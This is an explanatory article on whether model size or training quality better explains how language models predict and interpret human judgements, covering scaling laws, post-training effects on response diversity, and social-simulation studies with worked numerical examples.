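# Model size, training quality and how well language models capture nuanced human judgement

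## Size, training and human judgement: what is being compared

Large language models learn from large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Companies turn them into chat assistants, and researchers use them as stand-ins for people in surveys and psychological experiments. Both uses depend on how well a model captures human judgement: what people mean, what they choose, and which answers they like. Models differ a good deal in this, and the difference can come from their size, their training, or both.

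*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Esther asks her friend Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?", and he replies, "I have to work". Juan has declined without saying so, and linguists call this kind of unstated meaning an implicature. To understand him, a model has to treat his remark as an answer to the question, use the everyday fact that someone at work on Friday night cannot be at a party, and conclude "no". A larger model might do better here because it has room for more such facts, or a better-trained one because its training made it more likely to read remarks as answers. These two explanations are hard to tell apart, partly because "size", "training" and "judgement" each cover several things.

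### How developers make a language model

A model's size is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) it contains, usually given in billions (B). Pretraining is the first stage of setting these parameters. The model receives a passage and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens to produce a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow requests.

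Everything after that is post-training. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on requests paired with good answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, and only the training data changes. Preference tuning uses comparisons in which people, or another model, pick the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a preference model to those choices and then train the language model to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the preference model and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers. In reasoning training, the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. It receives a reward when a fixed rule confirms that answer, for instance when a sum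 is right or a program passes its tests, but few questions of morals or taste have such a rule.

"Training quality" here means everything about training except the parameter count: the amount and quality of the data, and the post-training.

The training stages differ enormously in how much data they use. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every stage of a model family (models of several sizes from one developer, with similar training), including the data. Pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens and was followed by a shorter "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens that emphasized mathematics, code and general knowledge. For the 7B assistant version, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists about 2.2 million examples in the last round of instruction tuning, 260,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The stages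 also overlap, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the midtraining mix. Their "base" model has therefore already been trained on the kind of text that post-training uses, and comparing such a base model with its assistant version will probably understate the effect of instruction data.

Even this small amount of training can change a model's answers a great deal. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers fitted to the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the human texts as more AI-like. Post-training made the answers worse on average. On another task, judging whether statements with and without negation are true, post-training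 corrected answers that several base models had got wrong even though their internal states contained the information. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model is too small to represent a judgement.

### Size, data and compute

Researchers use "scale" for three quantities: the number of parameters, the amount of training data in tokens, and the training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. A rule of thumb connects them:

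training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to make a prediction for one token and about four more to work out the corrections.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that the model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens using 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs. *UberWeb* (2026) puts the training of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 36 trillion tokens and 3.7 × 10²³ FLOPs. The Qwen model has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, but its developers trained it on 120 times as much text, so its training took slightly more compute.

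A claim that "scale helps" therefore needs to specify how scale is measured. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) use training compute in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*. They evaluate 85 models with budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs and look for the best balance of parameters and data at each budget, so more compute in their series generally means both a larger model and more text. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) plot their results against parameter count instead in *SimBench*.

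Even the parameter count can be ambiguous, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token. The largest Qwen3 model, for example, has 235 billion parameters and activates 22 billion. The compute rule uses the active count. However, Li (2026) found in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the total count better predicts how many facts a model can recall, accounting for 67% of the variation among mixture-of-experts models, compared with 41% for the active count.

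### What "capturing judgement" can mean

Nuanced human judgement can mean inferring what a speaker intends, as with Juan's reply. Questions about what a speaker intends usually have a right answer, the one most listeners reach.

A model can also be judged on how well it predicts people's answers. The standard is then the answers people actually give, including their mistakes and prejudices, and where people disagree the model has to reproduce the disagreement. The share of people who give each possible answer is the response distribution, and its entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants and scored models on how well they predicted each person's responses. Hu and colleagues instead predict how whole groups split, using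 20 datasets that range from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas.

The remaining meaning of capturing human judgement is giving the answer that people prefer. Preference tuning aims at this, and size can matter surprisingly little for it. UT Austin's *How models are made* summarises a 2022 experiment in which raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The result applies to the prompts in that experiment, and it concerns helpfulness, which is quite different from predicting what people do.

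A model can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. One question in SimBench describes a train that will kill five people unless someone flips a switch and sends it down a side track, where it will kill two. Suppose 70 people in 100 would flip the switch and 30 would do nothing. An assistant that recommends flipping with near certainty gives the majority's answer, and most users may well like it. But that answer is a poor forecast of what the 100 people would do, because it gives almost no probability to doing nothing.

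Hu and colleagues found this pattern across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. On a scale where 100 is a perfect forecast, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree, but lowered them on questions where people are most divided. Popularity with users is not a good proxy for forecasting ability either. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.71 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and at 0.94 with a test of knowledge and reasoning. These correlations are rough because they come from only eight models.

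### Scoring one question in several ways

We also use the train question to define the measures. With the split still at 70 to 30, we compare a confident forecast (95% "flip"), a moderate one (60%) and an even guess.

| Measure | Confident (95/5) | Moderate (60/40) | Even guess (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
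| Total variation distance | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence, people to model | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| KL divergence, model to people | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the model's most probable option. "Flip" is the most probable option in both forecasts, so both match 70 people. When questions have right answers, accuracy is the share the model gets right. Ruis and colleagues, for instance, count an implicature as understood when the model gives "which means no" a higher probability than "which means yes".

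Negative log-likelihood is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what each person did, averaged over people. Each of the 30 who did nothing adds 3.00 to the total under the confident forecast (−ln 0.05) and only 0.92 under the moderate one (−ln 0.40). By this measure the confident forecast is worse than an even guess, although its accuracy is higher. A perfect forecast of 70 to 30 would still score 0.61, the entropy of the answers, because people disagree and no single forecast for the whole group can remove that disagreement.

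Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. With two options, it equals the gap on either one, which here is 0.25 for the confident forecast and 0.10 for the moderate one. Hu and colleagues convert this distance into a score by comparing it with the distance of an even guess, so a score of 0 means the forecast is no better than an even guess. On this question alone, the moderate forecast scores 50 and the confident one scores −25.

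KL divergence from people to model sums p × ln(p/q) over the options, where p is the share of people and q is the model's probability. It equals the negative log-likelihood minus the entropy, which is the part of the error that a better forecast could remove. Swapping p and q gives a different number, and the difference can be large when a forecast is extreme. A forecast of 100% "flip" makes the divergence from people to model infinite, because it assigns zero probability to something that 30 people did, but the divergence from model to people is only 0.36. Hu and colleagues associate pretraining with the people-to-model direction and RLHF with the reverse, which is one explanation of why post-training narrows a model's answers.

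The choice of measure matters in real data too. In seven of the psychology experiments that Ziems and colleagues examined, the models' likelihood-based loss was only weakly related to their accuracy.

Researchers also obtain probabilities from different models in different ways. Hu and colleagues read base models' probabilities directly from the output, but asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages in words because those models forecast much better that way. Ruis and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's probabilities, so they scored the "yes" or "no" that it wrote. A comparison between a base model and an assistant may therefore involve two methods of questioning as well as two models.

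### Why size and training are hard to separate

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, points out that the providers of the most capable models almost always keep the parameter count secret. Without it, nobody comparing the chatbots people use can tell whether an advantage comes from better algorithms, better data or size. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's annual rating of AI developers, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes size. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists training data and training compute among the subjects on which companies are most opaque, so outsiders often lack those measures of scale as well.

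Researchers can estimate the size of a closed model. Li asked 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, questions at several levels of obscurity, and fitted a line that predicts parameter count from the share of correct answers. For a closed model, the estimate is accurate to within about a factor of three either way, so an estimate of 300 billion could mean anything from 100 billion to 900 billion. That margin is larger than the difference between neighbouring sizes among the six Qwen3 models that use all their parameters for every token. Nikolić's method uses how accurately a model continues famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. It gives only lower bounds and assumes that size affects the result more than every other influence.

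Knowing the sizes of two models is not enough to tell what is being compared, because a new generation usually changes several things at once. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers of Qwen3 doubled the pretraining data to 36 trillion tokens, increased the number of languages from 29 to 119, changed the architecture and added a reasoning mode. On standard benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge, mathematics and code, the new base models between 1.7B and 32B parameters performed about as well as Qwen2.5 base models roughly twice their size. It is unclear how much each change contributed to this gain.

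Comparisons within one generation are cleaner, but models of different sizes may still be trained differently. The Qwen Team trained its smaller Qwen3 assistants partly on the outputs of the larger ones, a technique called distillation, and used another post-training method for the larger ones. A gap between a small and a large Qwen3 assistant may therefore reflect the training as much as the size.

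What a study can establish depends on what it holds fixed. Ziems and colleagues evaluate 85 models that share an architecture and a source of text, so differences among them come from scale, although parameters and data grow together. Binz and colleagues compare base models with post-trained versions of the same models, which keeps size constant and isolates the effect of post-training. This comparison is possible only when developers release the base model, and Binz and colleagues note that no large base models are available for the latest Qwen generations. A ranking of finished products shows which one does better but not why. Yet researchers often neither examine nor document their choice between closed and more open models, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026).

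## What theory predicts about size and training

The theory is best developed for pretraining. Researchers measure progress there by the loss, which is the negative log-likelihood from the train example, averaged over the tokens of ordinary text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one formula to their final losses:

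L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Researchers call this equation the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results.

E is the entropy of natural text. Even a perfect predictor would have this much loss, because a writer could usually have continued in several ways. A/N^a is how much more loss the best possible model with N parameters has than that perfect predictor. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps.

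The last two terms shrink slowly. Doubling the parameters removes about 21% of the size term, and doubling the text removes about 18% of the data term. Halving the size term takes almost eight times the parameters, and halving the data term takes almost twelve times the text. Since the terms add up, greatly reducing one while the other stays large wastes compute. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Their 70B model, Chinchilla, used the same compute as the earlier 280B model Gopher but over four times as much text, and did better on a wide range of tests.

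Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers use far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run.

### A large model on little text against a small model on much

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens is closer to later practice. It has one twenty-fifth as many parameters as GPT-3, is trained on 13 times as much text, and takes about half the compute to train. The table gives the predicted loss for both models under three sets of constants.

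| Constants | Model | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 175B, 300B tokens | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.002 |
| Published | 7B, 4T tokens | 0.183 | 0.122 | 1.994 |
| Published, before rounding | 175B, 300B tokens | 0.062 | 0.221 | 1.976 |
| Published, before rounding | 7B, 4T tokens | 0.186 | 0.105 | 1.985 |
| Re-estimated | 175B, 300B tokens | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
| Re-estimated | 7B, 4T tokens | 0.182 | 0.051 | 2.050 |

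With the published constants, the two models are nearly equal, at about 2.0 each, because the 7B model's disadvantage in size almost exactly cancels its advantage in data.

The other constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure and fitted the formula again. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the hundreds of billions, and that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed. The published fit implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the new fit gives about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

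Under the re-estimate, the 175B model has a small lead of 0.041. The typical probability (geometric mean) it gives to the actual next token is 13.4%, against 12.9% for the 7B model. To catch up, the 7B model needs about 3.2 trillion tokens under the published constants, but more than 300 trillion under the re-estimate. The formula therefore supports the general idea that text can replace parameters, but it is a poor guide to how much text is needed.

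Both models are also well outside the range of the original experiments, which stopped at 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula predicts high-compute training runs from lower-compute ones, and the formula's errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

D also measures only the number of training tokens, not their content, and this limitation matters more for comparing size with training quality. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) added a term for data quality and tested it by putting varying amounts of noise into the training data. Cleaner data gave predictably lower loss and could make up for a substantially smaller model. However, noise is a crude proxy for quality, so these results don't show whether, for example, models learn more about people from well-written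 dialogue than from product listings.

### Why lower loss should mean better predictions of people

E is the entropy of the text, so the other two terms sum to the KL divergence from human text to the model. As they shrink, the model's probabilities move closer to those of human text.

To predict text well, a model also has to infer something about the writer. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a text as the product of someone with beliefs and desires, who forms an intention to communicate and then chooses words to carry it out. The model receives only the words, but the earlier ones narrow down which beliefs and desires could have produced them. In a story, Juan may respond to Esther's invitation with "I have to work", and she may reply "What a shame, next time then". Her reply is much easier to predict if the model has recognised that he is declining.

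This argument's weak point is that text is not a random sample of human behaviour. People write more about surprising choices than about routine ones, and some groups write far more than others. Ziems and colleagues note that web text underrepresents the cultural contexts needed to understand many social and psychological tasks. Lower loss on such text makes a model better at predicting the people who wrote it, who may differ a good deal from survey participants.

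### Why the average can hide rare and subtle cases

Average loss is also an imprecise measure of nuance. Michaud, Liu and colleagues propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns them in order of how often they are useful. Suppose the k-th most useful skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+s). A model that has learned the first n skills then has a remaining loss roughly proportional to 1/n^s. The loss therefore falls smoothly as a power law, like the terms in the Chinchilla formula, even though the model learns each skill all at once.

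*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this picture to explain how size and data interact. The number of parameters limits how many skills a model can hold, and the training text limits which rare skills appear often enough for the model to learn. Repeating the same text adds no new rare skills, so a larger model helps less when fresh text runs out. The Chinchilla formula doesn't capture this interaction because it treats size and data as separate terms.

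*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) provides some direct evidence of sudden learning beneath a smooth average. It tracked the loss on a million individual tokens during training. The loss on a given token tended to drop within a limited period, at widely different stages for different tokens. This fits the theory of Michaud and colleagues but does not establish that each drop corresponds to a skill.

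Suppose that recognising indirect refusals matters for one token in 10,000, and that learning to do it cuts a model's loss on those tokens from 3 to 1. The model's average loss falls by 0.0002, which is a fortieth of the difference between the 175B and 7B models under the published constants, and that difference already looked negligible. Two models with the same average loss could therefore differ completely in how they understand Juan.

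Rare words give a partial check. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) compared models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and found that the larger ones improved mainly on frequent words. But a rare inference can involve only common words, as in "I have to work."

If frequency determines what a model learns, then how well it captures nuance depends on its training data as well as its size. When a developer adds more dialogue full of hints, more of the training data requires interpreting hints, and a small model may then learn that skill earlier than a large model trained on ordinary web pages.

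### Why post-training can pull the other way

Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to anything that people write. Researchers call such an objective mass-covering, because the model has to spread its probability over every answer that people give. Reinforcement learning instead aims to maximise the average reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that this aim alone leads a model to put all its probability on the single answer with the highest reward, and none on answers that are only slightly worse. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

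Developers limit this by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible result is then

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives two answers 60% and 40%, matching people exactly, and the reward for the more popular answer is higher by 0.25. With a strong penalty (β = 0.5) the new split is 71/29. With β = 0.1 it is 95/5, and with β = 0.05 the less popular answer almost vanishes, at 0.4%. A modest and perhaps quite reasonable preference among raters has become near-certainty.

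Raters often disagree. Korbak and colleagues report that those who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72% of the time. The preference model gives each answer a single score, so disagreement can show up only as a smaller gap between scores.

Hu and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the direction of the KL divergence. This explanation applies when a model cannot match its target exactly. The people-to-model direction then favours covering all of the target, while the reverse is mode-seeking, meaning it favours concentrating on one peak. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) think this explanation is incomplete, because the target itself is usually narrow already. The example above supports them, because with only two answers a model can match a 95/5 target exactly, and it ends up at 95/5 whichever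 divergence it minimises.

If both answers receive the same reward, the formula leaves their ratio at 60/40, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to erase disagreement. It will when the reward favours one side and the penalty is weak. When GX-Chen and colleagues raised the rewards for good but unlikely answers, their models gave more varied answers without losing quality.

Instruction tuning keeps the mass-covering objective of pretraining, so any narrowing of the model's output has to come from the tuning examples. If those examples contain one careful answer per request, all in a similar tone, a model that covers them all will still be narrow, and more varied examples should help.

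### What confidence costs and gains

The effect of narrowing depends on how much people agree. For each of two questions, the table gives the negative log-likelihood of an even forecast and a confident one, and the lowest score any forecast for the whole group could reach.

| People's answers | Even forecast (50/50) | Confident forecast (95/5) | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.69 | 1.23 | 0.67 |
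| 95/5 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The even forecast is nearly perfect on the divided question, and the confident forecast scores 0.54 worse. The confident forecast is perfect on the question where 95% agree, and the even forecast scores 0.49 worse. The two forecasts score equally well when about 78% of people give the majority answer.

On a test with equal numbers of the two kinds of question, the confident forecaster would score 0.71 on average and the even one 0.69. These scores are close, although the two forecasters behave in opposite ways. An average over a mixed benchmark can therefore hide a large effect of post-training, and whether that effect looks positive or negative may depend on which questions the researchers included. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting questions by the entropy of people's answers.

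Confidence also improves the score only if the model correctly identifies the answer most people give. If 95% of people choose one option and the model puts 95% on the other, its score is 2.85, far worse than the score for an even guess. So the same post-training could help a large model, which usually identifies the majority answer correctly, and harm a small one.

### Whether post-training adds abilities or only brings them out

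Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. On this view, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training teaches it which style and format to use with users. If this is right, a few good examples should be enough for post-training.

They tested this by fine-tuning a 65B base model on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers, about 750,000 tokens in all, without preference tuning. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and DaVinci003's, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. The fine-tuned model also did better than a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. In experiments with a 7B model, more varied requests and better answers improved the ratings, while more examples of the same kind had little effect.

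This is strong evidence that a large base model needs little tuning to produce answers that people like, but weaker evidence about its ability, because crowd workers may reward style. Zhou and colleagues also noticed that loss on held-out text did not track the quality of the answers, so they chose among versions of the model by hand. Although loss is a reasonable guide to how well a model predicts people, it is evidently not a guide to how much they will like its answers.

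Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured style and ability separately. They tuned one 8B model on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The mathematics-tuned model solved 46.5% of new problems, and the LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers in pairs, it preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answer in 84% of cases and the other model's in under 1%. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. Raghavendra et al. concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

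Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that much of this dispute is about definitions. They measure how many bits of information a researcher must add to a base model, as a prompt, training examples or changed parameters, for it to reach a given score. The 32B Olmo 3 base model reached 72% on school mathematics with 4,358 added bits, about the length of a short paragraph. Without added information, none of the base models they tested solved more than 30%. Higher scores can need much more information, which they say explains the steady gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found.

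The 7B Olmo 3 base model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, adding more than about 10,000 bits hardly helped, because good performance was already easy to reach. Part of this difference may come from direct practice, since the developers had included the benchmark's training problems in post-training.

The formula from Korbak and colleagues suggests why reinforcement learning often brings out existing abilities. It multiplies the base model's probabilities, so an answer with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards. But the type of training alone does not determine whether a model learns something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not otherwise produce, while reinforcement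 learning under a strong penalty may only amplify existing behaviour.

The hypothesis seems right that useful behaviour often takes very little added information, but it seems too strong if it means that post-training never improves reasoning. These experiments mostly concern mathematics, translation and following instructions. For human judgement, Laubrock's results suggest that post-training has plenty of existing information to bring out, but also that it can make such information harder to reach, which the hypothesis does not cover.

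### Predictions that experiments can test

- If developers keep the recipe fixed and add scale, the loss on people's answers should fall smoothly. Gains should be smaller or later for situations and populations that are rare in the training text. A common type of choice on which scale made no difference would count against the link between predicting text and predicting people.
- Small models trained on more or better text should match older, larger ones on common kinds of judgement. Any remaining advantage of size should be clearest where a judgement depends on many rare facts or conventions.
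- Post-training that rewards one answer should improve forecasts where people agree and worsen them where people are divided. The harm should grow as the penalty weakens, and it should be absent when the reward treats the competing answers as equally good.
- Post-training should improve forecasts more in large models than in small ones, because large models more often know what the majority thinks.
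- If post-training only brings out existing abilities, a little tuning should give most of the improvement in understanding hints, and the better base model should remain better after tuning. Steady gains from more tuning data, or small models that overtake much larger ones given the same tuning, would suggest that post-training adds something new.
- People may prefer the answers of a model that forecasts them worse. A ranking by preference and a ranking by negative log-likelihood should differ most on questions that divide people.

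## Experiments that add scale and keep the training recipe fixed

Ziems and colleagues gave 85 models three tests of how well they predict people. The models differ only in the scale of their training. They come from an earlier project, have between 0.2 and 12 billion parameters, use the Qwen3 architecture and were trained on DCLM, a collection of web text. All of them are base models, so post-training does not affect the results.

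The test of opinions used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as family and religion. Each prompt describes a group by region, sex, generation, education, class, religiosity and urban or rural residence. The model predicts how the group answered a question, and its error is the KL divergence between the group's answers and the model's predicted probabilities.

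The test of behaviour used Psych-101, a large collection of psychological experiments that Binz and colleagues published in 2025. The model receives a transcript of a participant's actions so far, such as which of four buttons she pressed and how many points she won, and predicts her next choice. Ziems and colleagues built the remaining test from *Americans' Changing Lives*, a study that interviewed the same people six times between 1986 and 2019. The model receives a person's earlier answers and predicts their 2019 answer.

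In all three tests the error fell as compute grew, roughly following a power law:

log(error) ≈ α + β × log(compute)

Here β is negative and sets how quickly the error falls. This line explains 97% of the variation in error on Psych-101, 88% on the panel study and 85% on the survey. The improvement is very regular, as the theory of pretraining predicts, although a regular improvement can still be slow. Training on ordinary web text was enough to produce it.

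### Why these runs do not isolate size

Ziems and colleagues fitted their lines to the best model at each compute budget. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) describes the usual way of finding that model. For each budget, researchers train models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that all use the same amount of compute. They then plot loss against parameter count, fit a parabola, and take its lowest point as the compute-optimal size.

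If parameters and training text grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, 100 times the compute means ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. The trend across compute budgets therefore shows only their combined effect. Comparing models within one budget doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because larger models train on less text.

The 85 models combine many sizes with many amounts of training text, so they could in principle be used to separate the effects of the two. This would mean fitting the survey errors with a formula that has separate terms for parameters and tokens, like the Chinchilla law. Ziems and colleagues report the errors only against compute, so their results support the claim that scale helps but don't establish whether model size helps on its own.

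### Populations that are rare in the training text

The models in the controlled series are small, so Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 released base models with up to 70 billion parameters. They combined each model's scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming into one measure of general ability. This measure explained 60% of the variation in survey error among the models for Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan.

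Ziems and colleagues suspected that the training text was responsible. They counted mentions of ten large cities per country in a one-billion-token sample of DCLM. Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times, Pakistani cities 3,627 times and cities in Myanmar 761 times. They published counts for eight countries and found a rank correlation of 0.8 between mentions and how well general ability explained the survey error.

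This correlation shows that a model's general ability predicts its survey error better for countries that the text mentions often. It does not show that models are more accurate for those countries, though there is some evidence that they are. The lowest error that any of the 35 models reached was 0.23 for India, whose cities appeared 12,601 times, and 0.48 for Myanmar. However, city names are a crude measure, because a hotel listing that mentions Toronto contains little about what Canadians believe.

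Scale also matters for Myanmar, despite the weak link among released models. In the controlled series, compute explained 90% of the variation in Myanmar's error. The results probably differ because developers of released models include very different amounts of text about Myanmar, which general benchmarks don't measure. Training every model on the same source removes that difference, so the effect of scale becomes visible. If this is right, the choice of training text matters a good deal for predicting people who rarely appear in it, even between models of similar general ability.

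### Choices that scale did not help

Results on Psych-101 improve overall, but they differ widely between experiments. Ziems and colleagues expect no benefit from scale alone in at least a third of the experiments. In one of these, loss did not fall with compute. In the other seven, loss is only weakly related to accuracy, so a lower loss may not lead to more correct predictions.

These seven results depend on the measure used. In five of them, the loss still fell significantly as compute grew. The experiments are therefore evidence that scale may not improve accuracy, but weaker evidence that it fails to improve predictions of how people's choices are distributed.

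Ziems and colleagues tested whether direct practice would help by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion) on 16 million tokens from Psych-101. They then compared model sizes on five experiments where scaling had looked weak and two where it had looked strong. Several of these experiments are "bandit" games, in which a person repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the rewards.

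| What participants did | Loss explained by compute (r²) | Accuracy explained by loss (r²) | Larger models better after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose between options with unknown rewards | 0.97 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Chose products using reviews of varying trustworthiness | 0.57 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Played a bandit game in a study of impatience | 0.39 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Learned new tasks without forgetting old ones | 0.82 | 0.08 | No |
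| Learned related tasks that could need different strategies | 0.84 | 0.11 | No |
| Chose between risky gambles | 0.57 | 0.01 | No |
| Played a bandit game in which rewards were linked | 0.00 | 0.75 | No |

"Yes" means that the largest model was significantly better than the smallest. The game from the study of impatience moved from weak to clear scaling after fine-tuning. Ziems and colleagues infer that it had scaled weakly because its participants differed from the people in the training text. On the other four weak experiments, the largest model was not significantly better in either family. The researchers conclude that models differ from people in how they handle these situations, for instance in how they respond to risk or apply what they learned about one option to another, and that more scale does not correct these differences.

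The two experiments with strong scaling show that this amount of fine-tuning can reveal an advantage of size. However, the test set contained only 520 transcripts across many experiments, so a modest advantage in any one of them could easily go undetected. If participants choose inconsistently, a flat result could also mean that the smallest model already predicts about as well as anyone can. And where the loss had fallen with compute before fine-tuning, fine-tuning may have given the small models what the large ones had gained from scale. Training would then be a substitute for size, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

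### How far the trend can be extended

Ziems and colleagues use their fitted lines to estimate how much compute would make the forecasts good. The best of the 35 released models has an error of 0.48 for Myanmar, and they estimate that this would approach zero with as little as 83 times the compute. They obtain the number from the slope of the Myanmar line, which is −0.25:

10^(0.48/0.25) ≈ 83

This assumes that the error falls by 0.25 whenever compute grows tenfold. But their stated law relates the logarithm of the error to the logarithm of compute. A slope of −0.25 then means that tenfold compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.25), or 0.56. The result of using 83 times the compute is

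0.48 × 83^(−0.25) ≈ 0.16

This is a useful improvement, but it leaves a third of the error. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 8,500 times the compute, and under a power law the error never reaches zero.

The slope may come from a plot with a linear scale for the error, in which case the arithmetic is right. The forecast would still be unreliable, because a straight line that reaches zero at 83 times the compute goes negative beyond that point. KL divergence cannot be negative, so the real curve has to flatten. Sampling error also limits how low the measured error can go. Ziems and colleagues included groups with as few as 30 respondents, and with four possible answers, a sample of 30 differs from its own population by a KL divergence of about 0.05 on average.

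A further problem is that the slope and the starting point come from different models. The slope comes from training runs of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, while Yi 1.5 34B, one of the 35 released models, took about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs by the usual rule for estimating training compute, over 7,000 times as much. Long extrapolations can work. Ziems and colleagues cite a case in which a scaling law predicted a 25B model's loss to within 0.2%, from runs with a three-hundredth of the compute. However, that case involved one recipe and one model series, and they advise treating their own forecasts as rough magnitudes.

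Their other forecasts should be read with similar caution. For one bandit game, they estimate that 40 times the compute would raise accuracy from 72% to 90%, which is possible only if people's choices are that predictable. A plain power law doesn't account for human inconsistency because it has no constant term like the E in the Chinchilla formula.

They are more pessimistic about the panel study. Yi 1.5 34B predicted 65% of the 2019 answers correctly, and they estimate that five more percentage points would take over 1,000 times the compute. Their upper limit of 77% seems to come from extending a straight line between loss and accuracy down to zero loss. But if the loss is the usual negative log-likelihood, a model with zero loss gives every actual answer a probability of 1, so its accuracy is 100%. In that case the relationship can't stay linear, and 77% is not a real limit. Their conclusion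 that progress on this task will be slow is more plausible because it depends less on what happens at zero loss.

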